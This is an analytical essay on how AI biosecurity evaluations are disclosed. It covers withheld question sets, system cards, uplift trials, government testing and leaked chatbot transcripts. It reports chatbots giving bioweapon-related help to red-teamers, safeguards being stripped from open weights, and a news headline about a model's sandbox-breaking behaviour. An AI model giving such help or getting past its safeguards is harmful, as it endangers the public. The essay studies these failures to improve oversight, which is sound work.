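People who write biology test questions may withhold them for two reasons. A question about a dangerous procedure can be an information hazard because someone could learn from it how to cause harm, especially if it is printed with its answer. Questions published online may also end up in the text that a developer uses to train a model. The model can then score well by remembering the answers, a problem known as contamination.

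Access to a withheld question set should depend on why it is withheld. If its owners fear only contamination, they can show the questions to anyone who promises not to post them, and publish the whole set when they retire it. Hazardous questions remain hazardous after retirement, so their readers need vetting. Owners may also hide harmless questions to prevent contamination, so secrecy is not evidence that a set is dangerous.

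Readers often can't tell whether questions were withheld to keep results valid or to prevent misuse. Zhang and colleagues used eight sets in their study of novices, some public and some proprietary. They had participants promise not to share the questions, and they gave each set a code name to hinder cheating. They present the promise as one of several measures for privacy and data integrity, which suggests a concern for valid results. In their impact statement, however, they attribute the paper's omissions to the risk of misuse. They do not say which concern led them to leave out the questions from any particular set.

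Public questions also caused problems in a study with human participants, a few of whom found questions from two of the sets posted in full online. The two sets were Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test at the limits of expert knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills in biology. The researchers stopped collecting answers to Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 0.278, compared with 0.211 for the best model working alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the back-and-forth between person and model. Leaked answers could also have contributed, although nothing in the paper shows that anyone used them.

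### The novices and the experts

The study's headline figure, that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, is probably a ratio of odds. Novices with models gave about 17 right answers for every 83 wrong ones, and controls gave about 5 for every 95. The ratio of these odds is 3.9, which is close to 4.16 given the rounding.

The total combines two different experiments. Ten people, whom the researchers class as having non-STEM backgrounds, answered the six written sets over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds, who could program in Python, worked on the two sets that required coding, usually one task each. Alternating suits a small group because it allows for differences in ability. But ten people are a narrow basis for claims about novices in general, and some participants already had experience testing language models.

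On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses, novices scored 5.1% without language models and 27.7% with them. Experts who had the internet but no models scored 22.2%. The novices had up to an hour and a half for each question and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes, which may partly explain the novices' lead. On a set about general laboratory methods in molecular biology, the experts scored higher than the novices, 32.5% to 25.3%.

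### "Informed openness"

Zhang and colleagues concede an attention hazard in their impact statement but justify publishing by a principle of "informed openness", for which they cite a 2023 NSABB report and a UNESCO guide to generative AI in education and research. They do not define the principle or say what it would require an author to withhold.

The researchers concede an attention hazard, but the precaution they describe, leaving out operational detail, reduces a data hazard instead. The attention hazard comes from the conclusion, which is in the abstract. To reduce it, they would have had to publish less about where models help most, such as the scores for each set and for each part of the longest task. Readers also need those scores to judge the headline figure.

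The researchers also argue that the people who design safeguards need to know. That is a good reason to inform developers and officials, but the researchers could have done so privately. A stronger argument for publication is that outsiders can find weaknesses in the research that a private briefing might not reveal, such as the experts' shorter time limit. The statement does not include this argument or mention any outside review of the decision to publish, like the one Active Site obtained from its advisory board.

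Publication still seems the right choice. The question sets cover broad fields, so an attacker learns little from a score of 27.7%, while the finding is direct evidence about whether safeguards work.

### Three release policies

Readers of the study had no access to the Virology Capabilities Test. Zhang and colleagues describe only Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench as publicly released. Participants saw the virology questions after promising to keep them confidential, and the staff who collected the data could not see the answers. The study gives a short description of the test, its format and the scores, and reports that the leading model in an earlier test outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within the experts' own specialities. Readers have to trust that the marking scheme was right about virology.

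In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with answers. They argued that private tests limit research into measuring and reducing misuse. They particularly wanted a public test for unlearning, which means altering a trained model to remove specific knowledge.

To make publication safe, the group wrote questions near the hazardous knowledge instead of questions about it, on the assumption that a model that can't answer the former also lacks the latter. The group then dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two other specialists checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped assess the set against US export controls. The group gives hazard as the reason for leaving questions out, so in this case readers know why they are missing.

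Li and colleagues removed 122 sensitive biology questions and kept them as a private set to check the public one. They tested two open models before and after unlearning. On the public biology questions, one model fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and the other from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Both models scored about the same on the private questions, before and after. Li and colleagues conclude that the public set is a reasonable substitute for more dangerous knowledge. This was a clever use of withheld material, because they could publish the comparison without the questions. The evidence is limited, though, because they tested only two models, both sets of questions came from the same drafting process, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

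Because the questions are public, other researchers can also find faults in them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models could often pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. Removing the questions open to this shortcut cut WMDP's biology set by about a third, from the 1,273 questions listed in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) to 868. Unlearning researchers still use WMDP as a standard test, as *UnlearningSoup* (2026) shows.

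Because the questions are public, developers' training data may now include them. Li and colleagues had a related worry from the start, because they drew many questions from open-access papers that were probably already in models' training data. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, four open models score between 78.1% and 86.4% on the biology questions. Readers can't tell how much of those scores came from memorization rather than understanding.

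BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts from July 2026, falls between these two policies. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, test whether models refuse dangerous requests and still answer harmless ones. Fifteen specialists wrote the prompts, which the researchers sorted by the risk of their topics. The tiers are also a proposal for who should receive answers from a model:

| Tier | Prompts | Who should receive answers |
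|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted researchers who test safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

Access to the prompts does not follow the tiers. Marshall and colleagues write in the abstract that they "release" BioTIER, but their data availability statement limits it to organisations that have a track record in AI safety research and send a reasonable request to SecureBio. The statement gives no criteria for an adequate record. A university virologist who doubts the classification might therefore have more trouble getting the prompts than an AI developer would.

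The researchers could have published the 144 harmless prompts without any hazard. Contamination would be a good reason to withhold them, since a developer could train its model to answer those prompts and make it appear less restrictive than it is. The availability statement gives no reason. Elsewhere the researchers acknowledge this danger, and they have kept back a separate group of prompts to detect it. If a model handles the shared prompts much better than the reserved ones, its developer has probably trained it on the shared ones.

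In one case, the researchers said they withheld a theme's name "for safety". The theme was one of the riskiest, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. This masking is reasonable because developers with access to the question set can fix the weakness in their models, while the public learns only that it exists.

The paper could be criticized for disclosing too much elsewhere. It includes sample prompts from all three tiers, although masked examples would have shown the format just as well. Prompts without answers pose little data hazard, but sorting topics by danger can shorten an attacker's search, creating the attention hazard that Bostrom describes.

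Marshall and colleagues also name every model they tested and publish refusal rates on a public tracker, to reward developers whose models refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. An attacker could use the tracker to find a permissive model, but would hardly need it, because the least restrictive model alone answered 95.2% of the prompts in the two upper tiers. Regulators and customers, meanwhile, learn a lot from the tracker.

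### What a percentage hides

The same percentage can reflect very different abilities on different tests. WMDP questions have four options, so guessing will score about 25%. The Virology Capabilities Test requires the person or model to pick out every correct statement from a list, with no credit if there is any mistake. The lists in such sets had between four and ten statements. Tossing a coin for each statement would get a list of four entirely right about 6% of the time, a list of five about 3% and a list of ten about 0.1%. The novices' 27.7% was therefore well above chance, whereas the same score on WMDP would be close to guessing. The controls' 5.1% may have been little better than chance. Owners could publish the score expected from guessing without revealing any question.

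Low scores can also come from bad questions. *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, reports that experts reviewed the 20 multiple-choice questions that models most often got wrong and found possible faults in many of them. It therefore uses the pattern of errors mainly to identify questions that need checking. Such faults are common in multiple-choice tests generally. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes an audit of 12 question sets, all of which had flaws such as badly written questions or questions already online. Removing badly written questions changed the ranking of the models more than removing questions at random did.

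Errors in an answer key lower the scores of models that answer correctly and raise the scores of models that have memorised the key. Outsiders can look for such errors in a public question set, but they depend on the owners of a secret set to look for and report them.

Marking rules can also distort a comparison. In one part of the long virology task, Zhang and colleagues accidentally left a section worth three of the ten marks out of the participants' instructions, so they scored people on the other seven marks but models on all ten. They also gave models zero for each refusal, and two of the four models refused most or all of that task, so a low average could reflect strong safeguards rather than a lack of knowledge. The researchers disclose both problems, and readers would probably have misread the scores if they hadn't.

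On BioTIER, refusing a dangerous prompt counts as success. The highest refusal rate on the two upper tiers was 96.4%, but the same model answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts. When the researchers retested four models within weeks, the rates for three of them had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points, so an undated score may reflect safeguards that are no longer in place.

The hardest thing to work out from a score is how much a model would help with real misuse. Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score on WMDP is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed for a weapon. They expect a low score to be more informative, since a model that lacks the knowledge probably can't help. They respond to the objection that equipment and materials are the real obstacle by arguing that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make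 these easier to get. That may be true in time, but their questions do not measure how easy equipment and materials are to get.

Marshall and colleagues count every substantive answer a model gives, whether or not it is correct or usable, and treat the result as an upper bound on access to information.

A model's score is also a poor guide to what its user will get from it. On the molecular biology set, the best model scored 49.2% working alone, while novices using models scored 25.3%. The researchers had also given those novices the right question to ask, whereas someone with a real project would first have to recognise the problem and then judge whether the answer was any good.

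## Test reports by AI developers and government institutes

Developers publish many of their biology results in system cards, which are public reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. They usually release a card with a new model and use it to explain why they consider the risk acceptable. They also choose which evidence to include, so anyone who doubts their judgement has to argue from that evidence.

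### From a blog post to thirteen pages

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), an early report, gives only the conclusions of its tests. Anthropic called the details "highly sensitive" and withheld them. Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information from a version of Claude without its public safeguards. The model could sometimes give accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. It did so rarely in most of the areas tested but frequently in others. Anthropic thought the risk could become real within two to three years if developers did nothing.

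The company had good reason not to name the areas, since doing so would have risked drawing the attention of people who might misuse them. It also developed quantitative tests and could have published some of the scores without naming the subjects tested.

The conclusion that most needed evidence was Anthropic's claim that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with the internet alone. Anthropic later listed measuring that speed-up against a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run, so the claim seems to have rested largely on the experts' impressions. Readers who saw the words "highly sensitive" could easily have assumed that a hidden measurement supported it.

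Developers commissioned more work than the public saw. In *Written Statement*, Casagrande (2023) told a US Senate forum that Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy he chaired, had been working with developers since February 2023 on projects that included red-teaming and controlled experiments.

Anthropic's reports then grew longer. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) described models as approaching or exceeding expert knowledge in some areas of biology, but still below the level at which Anthropic would consider the risk substantially higher. The November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 divides its biological results into ten subsections. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026 but did not release to the public, has about thirteen pages on chemical and biological tests.

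Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published regular Risk Reports, which assess all its models together, whereas each card covers one new model. The August *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks.

### What the reports print

Developers still differ widely in how much they publish about tests with people.

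| Report | People tested | Compared with | Results printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, blog post, 2023 | Biosecurity experts, number not given | No control group | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o card, 2024 | Experts and novices | Internet only | Pass rates in a chart |
| Meta, Llama 4 card, 2025 | Not given | Not given | None |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card, red-teaming | Over a dozen experts | No control group | Median uplift rating |
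| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card, protocol trial | 28 PhD-level biologists | Internet only | Average failures, and scores in a chart |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card, scenario trial | 10 PhD-level biologists | Earlier models | A verdict without scores |

Meta's model card for Llama 4, from April 2025, is the least informative of these. Meta mentions testing whether the model would help people towards chemical and biological weapons but gives no results or other numbers, an omission that information hazards don't explain. Readers can't tell whether Meta found no effect, found a small one, or ran a test too small to detect anything.

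The omission matters more for Llama 4 than it would for most models because Meta published the weights. Meta could not add safeguards later to copies people had already downloaded, and Gopal and colleagues had shown how cheaply others could remove the safeguards from an earlier Llama. Meta has since published more, including biology scores for several open models in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report*.

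Developers also choose different kinds of test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* counted the biology tests in several developers' cards. Benchmarks, which are question sets marked by computer, made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers these the only results that readers can clearly interpret, because the benchmarks' owners usually publish sample questions. For the other kinds of test, it finds too little information to tell what a given performance means.

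A developer's test report that consists mostly of benchmarks can look more transparent than one with expert trials, though benchmarks are further removed from what an attacker would have to do. Judging developers by how much of their evidence outsiders can interpret might encourage them to drop the more realistic tests. Asking for more detail about the trials would be better.

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic identifies the older tests it dropped and explains why. An earlier model had already reached the top of the scoring range on several, red-teaming had replaced another, and Anthropic had found problems with the tasks and scoring of others. It does not mark where it left out hazardous details about the remaining tests, so readers cannot tell which facts are missing.

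### The virology protocol trial

The most informative test in the card is a trial in which 28 PhD-level biologists wrote a laboratory protocol for producing a virus. The procedure is published but difficult. The biologists had no background in biological weapons or defence, and Anthropic gave each of them up to 16 hours within three days. Six had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task by itself five times.

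Each protocol received a mark out of 96. The rubric also had 18 "critical-failure gates", places where a single mistake would make the whole procedure fail. No participant wrote a protocol that would have worked. Biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and those with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The best protocol in each of these groups had two.

Anthropic had said it would consider the result notable if the model group averaged fewer than 1.8 failures. The group averaged well above that. Anthropic still describes the group's protocols as significantly better than the control group's, which is consistent with the model having helped, but not enough to meet the threshold.

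Readers of the card have quoted scores of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 for the control group, presumably as shares of the 96 points, which would be about 61 points against 36. Neither number appears in the card's text, so readers have to take them from a chart. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary, gives the chart's control score as 0.27. The most likely explanation is that the chart has two control groups, because Anthropic included an earlier trial of Opus 4.5 for comparison, with its own eleven control participants. The choice of control score affects how large the difference appears, since 0.64 is 1.7 times 0.37 and 2.4 times 0.27.

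Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by printing each group's average in a table. It could also have named its statistical test and given a p-value, neither of which appears in its account of the trial.

The claim of significance is still plausible. With twelve people in one group and six in the other, a difference must be about 1.06 standard deviations to reach the 5% level in an ordinary two-sided t-test. If the averages were 0.64 and 0.37, the result would be significant as long as the standard deviation was below about 0.25, which is a wide spread for scores between 0 and 1. The size of the effect is much less certain. With a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0.11 to 0.43.

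Comparisons between models are weaker still. In the earlier trial, people with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, 1.0 fewer than people with the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic points out that the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Chance may also have contributed, since each group had only ten people. People with Mythos Preview averaged 1.3 fewer failures than people with Opus 4.5, a difference only slightly larger than the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The trial is therefore better evidence that models help than that each new model helps more.

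In five attempts on its own, the model averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it, and every attempt scored at or above the middle of that group. On average, the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could write without them. Someone with less training might obtain a similar document, though they would be less able to spot its mistakes or carry it out. Anthropic did not include novices in the trial, so this remains untested.

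Anthropic names the group of viruses but not the specific virus. This seems a reasonable compromise, because it tells readers that the test was relevant to a serious threat. The company also withholds the rubric, the protocols and the gates that people failed. Biologists therefore can't check for themselves whether the 18 gates really are fatal mistakes, but withholding the list is sensible, as it is with other rubrics.

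The account of this trial also omits some details with no safety benefit, including who graded the protocols, whether the graders knew which group had written each one, and how Anthropic kept AI-written search results away from the control group. Anthropic could also have listed each participant's total score and number of critical failures, which would let outsiders repeat the significance test without learning which steps are difficult.

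### The threshold for known weapons

Anthropic uses results like these to decide whether a model has reached either of two thresholds. It reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

The evidence on CB-1 in the Mythos Preview card is mixed. Anthropic asked its red-team experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4 and treated a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability. The median was 2, which on the scale means specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. The model also passed the thresholds Anthropic had set for three automated virology tests. On one, the Virology Capabilities Test, it scored 0.574, compared with 0.221 for experts. But it fell short in the protocol trial and did worse than two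 older models on a test of getting past DNA suppliers' checks.

Mythos Preview narrowly passed the first of two long virology tasks, scoring 0.81 against a pass mark of 0.80. Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79. Anthropic reports the highest score from several versions of the model. This is sensible when looking for danger, but it could easily explain a gap that small.

However, Anthropic's decision to apply safeguards depended little on the hidden evidence. It wrote that it was hard to be confident whether any model had crossed the CB-1 threshold, but it applied the safeguards for that threshold anyway. Its policy allows it to analyse a threshold in less detail once the corresponding safeguards are in place. Applying safeguards despite this uncertainty is a sound way to handle evidence that outsiders can't see, because nobody has to trust a hidden result to feel safe. If a developer wrongly assumes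 that a model is dangerous, legitimate users lose some access.

Readers must then trust the safeguards instead. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests in early testing than its predecessor. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2's safeguards as equally robust.

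A fall in blocked requests could mean that the new filters stop fewer harmless questions or that they let more dangerous ones through. To tell which, readers would need the share of deliberate attacks that each version stopped under the same test. A developer can publish that share without describing the attacks.

### The threshold for novel weapons

The second threshold, CB-2, concerns weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic defined it as the ability to significantly help actors such as a moderately resourced team with expert members create and use such a weapon. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold. An error in that conclusion would be more dangerous than one on CB-1, because the company would leave out protections that the model needed.

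The red-teaming provides the clearest published support for Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic would have treated the ratings as a sign of CB-2 capability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given the model the top rating of 4. A 4 means the model gave rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer. Two biology experts gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4, so the result was well below the threshold. Anthropic published the scale and the rule, so readers can check the conclusion against them, but they can't check the ratings themselves or see what the experts asked.

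It is also uncertain how well experts can apply such a scale. A rating of 4 requires them to recognise an insight that few experts could have supplied, and they might miss one outside their own speciality. They may also rate the model too highly. Several found it most helpful on the subjects they knew least about, and one warned that this could be because they failed to notice its errors there.

In a second test, ten PhD-level biologists each had up to 16 hours with the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and outside experts graded the plans. Anthropic was looking for a single plan that was credibly executable and owed much to the model, and the graders found none. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no control group and reports no scores. Without a control group to help measure the model's contribution, the graders had to estimate it. As with Esvelt's ten biologists,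 ten failures are also compatible with a true success rate of about one in four.

The only automated test that Anthropic lists for CB-2 gave a less reassuring result. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies, supplied a task in which a person or model studies a few measurements of RNA sequences and then designs better sequences. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the US job market for machine learning in biology. The model's average score was higher than those of at least three-quarters of them, which met the first of Anthropic's two thresholds. It did not meet the second, which was to match the best person. Anthropic regards skill at this task as necessary but far from sufficient for designing a novel weapon.

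The decision therefore rests mainly on the experts' opinion that the model lacks scientific judgement. They found that it chose complicated plans over simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts and seldom challenged a user's mistaken assumptions. These faults are believable, and other researchers have reported similar ones. But Anthropic can't safely publish the plans and conversations that would show how serious the faults were.

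Readers also need to know how the CB-2 threshold is defined, and its wording has changed. Anthropic conceded in the Mythos Preview card that, on a very literal reading, many models already gave "significant help" to the relevant groups by making them more productive. It said it meant a much larger change, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the wording. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 either, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

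That statement is close to the spring definition, although it does not specify novel weapons. Anthropic had updated the threshold by August, and in its September card for Mythos 5.1 it described CB-2 as "functionally replacing rare expert talent", which sounds considerably harder to reach. The company had announced a revision in advance, so the new wording may simply express what it had meant all along. Still, a series of negative decisions is less informative if the threshold changes between them, and outsiders who can't see the evidence can hold the company to little besides the wording.

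*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, is an outside assessment of the September decision. The reviewers worked only from published material and agreed that the model had probably not crossed CB-2. But they thought the decision depended too heavily on a small number of people, possibly fewer than ten experts in all and only three for chemical weapons. They could not be sure how many experts there were, which is a fault in the card, since a headcount is harmless to publish.

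The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had underestimated the model on the RNA puzzle. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and a million tokens, the fragments of text by which developers measure and price a model's work. The reviewers estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The prices they cite suggest an even larger gap: $300 to $750 for a scientist's time and about $50 for the tokens, before the cost of computing. They recommend that Anthropic show how the score changes with a larger budget, which would be easy to publish and would answer the objection.

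They also complain that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May 2026. The gap may be longer, because the test they identify as the latest closely resembles the one in the Mythos Preview card, which came out earlier that spring.

Their most serious concern was that nobody outside the company appeared to have checked the biological evidence. Anthropic had given outside testers a version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for other risks, such as the model acting on its own. Access to unpublished material can change a reviewer's verdict on a developer's case or confirm that the case is weak. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on such material, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-driven research. No comparable review of the decision about biological risk seems to exist for Mythos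 5.1.

In November, the blogger thezvi quoted results from the new card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams worked on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to produce without Mythos 5.2. The corresponding estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was 8.4 days. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

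These figures support different conclusions. The time saved rose by nearly 80% in under two months, but this is the graders' estimate, not a comparison with people who worked without the model. The participants' opinions deserve even more caution, as RAND's exercise showed. The low feasibility scores are better evidence that the model remained below CB-2.

thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision but asked what number would have changed it. That is a fair question. The red-teaming rule for Mythos Preview shows that a developer can state such a number without giving anything away. If Anthropic stated one for feasibility or time saved before each round of testing, readers could at least tell whether the company had followed its own rule.

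### Trends from government institutes

Governments have set up their own testing bodies, which could provide some of the missing independence. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models from several developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared models with PhD-level biologists and described how the models' abilities were changing. It reported, for instance, that models had overtaken these biologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The institute publishes overall results and trends like these rather than the tasks themselves.

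The institute has the usual reasons for withholding tasks, which are the risks of misuse and contamination. As a government body, it probably has others. It relies on companies to let it test unreleased models, and they might be less willing if it published detailed results about their products. Its official standing could also make an attention hazard worse. An attacker might ignore a company's remark that its model is good at a certain step, but take more notice if government specialists identified that step as the one to worry about.

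A trend in test results can be informative even when readers can't tell how hard the tasks are, as long as they trust that the institute used the same tasks and gave the models similar tools. A claim that models have overtaken experts needs more support, because it depends on who the experts were and how hard they tried. An institute could publish how many experts took part, their fields and their time limits without revealing any task.

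Much of the institutes' work reaches the public through the developers. According to Help Net Security, the UK institute was among the outside bodies that tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic included a subsection of less than a page on biological red-teaming with the UK institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When a developer summarises an official test of its own model, readers can't tell whether the institute would have emphasised the same findings. A paragraph written by the institute would be more convincing, even if it contained no more detail.

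## Transcripts shown to journalists and officials

The public learns much of what expert testers find only from developers' accounts. In the months before April 2026, some testers gave their conversations with chatbots to The New York Times. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, which the newspaper published on 29 April, drew on more than a dozen of these conversations.

### More than a dozen conversations

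The newspaper obtained the conversations from members of a small group of experts whom AI companies enlist to look for catastrophic risks. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who conceived the 2023 classroom exercise, supplied several. The article also describes a long answer given to a scientist in the American Midwest, who asked for anonymity because he feared professional reprisal. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, described a test he had run for an AI company in the summer of 2025, but the article does not say whether he shared a transcript.

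The conversations covered choosing, acquiring, producing and delivering agents, and avoiding detection. The article names the products as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Google's Gemini and Deep Research, but gives no version numbers, so readers can't compare the answers with the test results in each model's system card.

At Relman's request, the newspaper left out the pathogen in his test and other specifics that might inspire an attack. It quoted only fragments of the other conversations. But it printed several of the ideas for delivery, which is the hardest part of its disclosure to defend. Readers needed to know only that chatbots had proposed ways of spreading an agent. Jens Kuhn, one of the newspaper's experts, told it that experienced people may struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon. If he is right, these ideas could be more useful to a skilled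 attacker than the name of a well-known pathogen.

Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* later repeated most of the newspaper's examples, as did Alexe (2026) in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, a commentary for a research network on extremism. Alexe masked the sensitive parts of screenshots from her own exchange with a chatbot, but she included the newspaper's examples unmasked.

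### A contract and a judgement of danger

Relman asked for the pathogen to be left out, and Esvelt held back conversations that he felt were too dangerous to share. Both omissions protect the public. Relman also would not name the chatbot he had tested, citing a confidentiality agreement with its maker, but that omission protects the company's information.

As with secret question sets, the remedy depends on why the information is secret. A model's name becomes much less sensitive once the product is on sale, and a company could let its testers reveal it after a fixed period.

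Relman said the company added some safeguards after his test, but he thought they were insufficient. Because he can't name the company, its customers don't know to ask what it changed, and it doesn't have to answer him in public. Anonymity may keep attackers away from a product while a weakness remains, but it also gives the company less incentive to fix it quickly.

The company might not have let an outsider test an unreleased product without a confidentiality agreement. The terms of Relman's agreement are not public, and one case can't show how common such restrictions are. Confidentiality agreements also don't always keep the model and results secret. OpenAI had participants in its GPT-4 trial sign them, but it named the model and published the scores itself.

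Esvelt's silence about the missing conversations has a different weakness, since readers have only his word for how dangerous they are. Like RAND's excerpts, the published conversations are also weak evidence of what the chatbots can do.

Another reason Anthropic withheld details from a September 2026 report on misuse of its models was that naming scientists might have accused innocent people of developing weapons. According to Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company had banned accounts linked to several scientists' research but did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries because it could not tell whether their work was legitimate.

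Anthropic showed that report to at least two outside experts before releasing it. One of them, the former defence official Andrew Weber, described the findings as examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which goes well beyond the company's own conclusion. Readers cannot tell whether Weber may have seen more than the public did or may have been more willing to assume the worst.

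### The companies' replies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all told the newspaper that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. OpenAI's spokesperson said that one example about delivery did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Google said its biologists had judged that Esvelt's conversations with an earlier Gemini model contained only public, harmless information. It added that its newest models would refuse the "more serious" requests, including the anonymous scientist's.

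Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act. She also said the company accepts some unnecessary refusals for the sake of caution. Her distinction is sound, and the MIT studies would have been better if they had tested for it. But nobody can apply it to these conversations without reading them, and a company has an interest in finding its own product harmless. The newspaper also has an interest because, as the article discloses, it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

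The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, which was the best check on both sides. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Kuhn thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan.

This was managed access, but the newspaper published remarks instead of results. It did not report how many of the seven experts thought any conversation would substantially help a novice, or whether any of them agreed with the companies. It could have asked each expert to rate every conversation on a simple scale, as RAND did with its plans, and published the ratings without describing any of the answers.

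### Successes without a count

A single dangerous answer in a transcript can prove that a safeguard failed, without a control group. A transcript is much weaker evidence of uplift. The scientists chose which conversations to share, and the article does not report how many others ended in refusals or nonsense. The questioners were also experts, who may have supplied part of the knowledge through their questions. Relman's experience somewhat weakens this last objection, since he said that the chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask it". But he could recognise a good answer, which a novice often can't.

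Rocco Casagrande's consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, tested models for several developers. In his statement to the Senate forum in December 2023, he said his team's red-teaming had found that models could give accurate, useful information at every stage of making a weapon. He conceded that this alone did not show whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a search engine or even a library would have supplied it just as well.

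His team also asked every question at least ten times, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time and a single transcript doesn't show that variation. The models answered almost all of the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. In another test, the team put more than a dozen questions to versions that simulated older models, asking them 10,000 times, and found that these versions did significantly worse.

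If a chatbot answers a question correctly one time in ten, someone who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one correct answer, but would still have to pick it out from the wrong ones. A journalist who receives only the transcript of a correct answer would think the model reliable. The scientists could have repeated their prompts and reported the success rate, which would have greatly helped readers judge the model's reliability while giving attackers almost no useful information.

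The transcripts also lack an internet-only control. Alexe compared the answers in her own test with the scientific literature and found them broadly consistent with public knowledge. She thinks such answers could still help a trained person by bringing scattered facts together, but she warns against "overreading chat outputs".

Some readers treated the transcripts as proof of harm. *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classes the story as an "incident" rather than a hazard. The entry's text, which the database marks as AI-generated and not the OECD's official view, calls the chatbots' plans "actionable", which the companies dispute. It also relies on the arrest of a doctor in India whom police accused of plotting an attack after consulting ChatGPT and AI-powered search. That case is evidence that someone with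 bad intentions may have turned to a chatbot, but it doesn't show that he got further than he would have without one. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the doctor had sought information already available online.

### The box at the White House

Researchers had privately shown officials their evidence three years earlier. According to the New York Times, Esvelt asked ChatGPT in 2023 to help him assemble a pathogen capable of mass killing, and it gave accurate instructions, including which materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them in a box to a White House meeting on biological risks.

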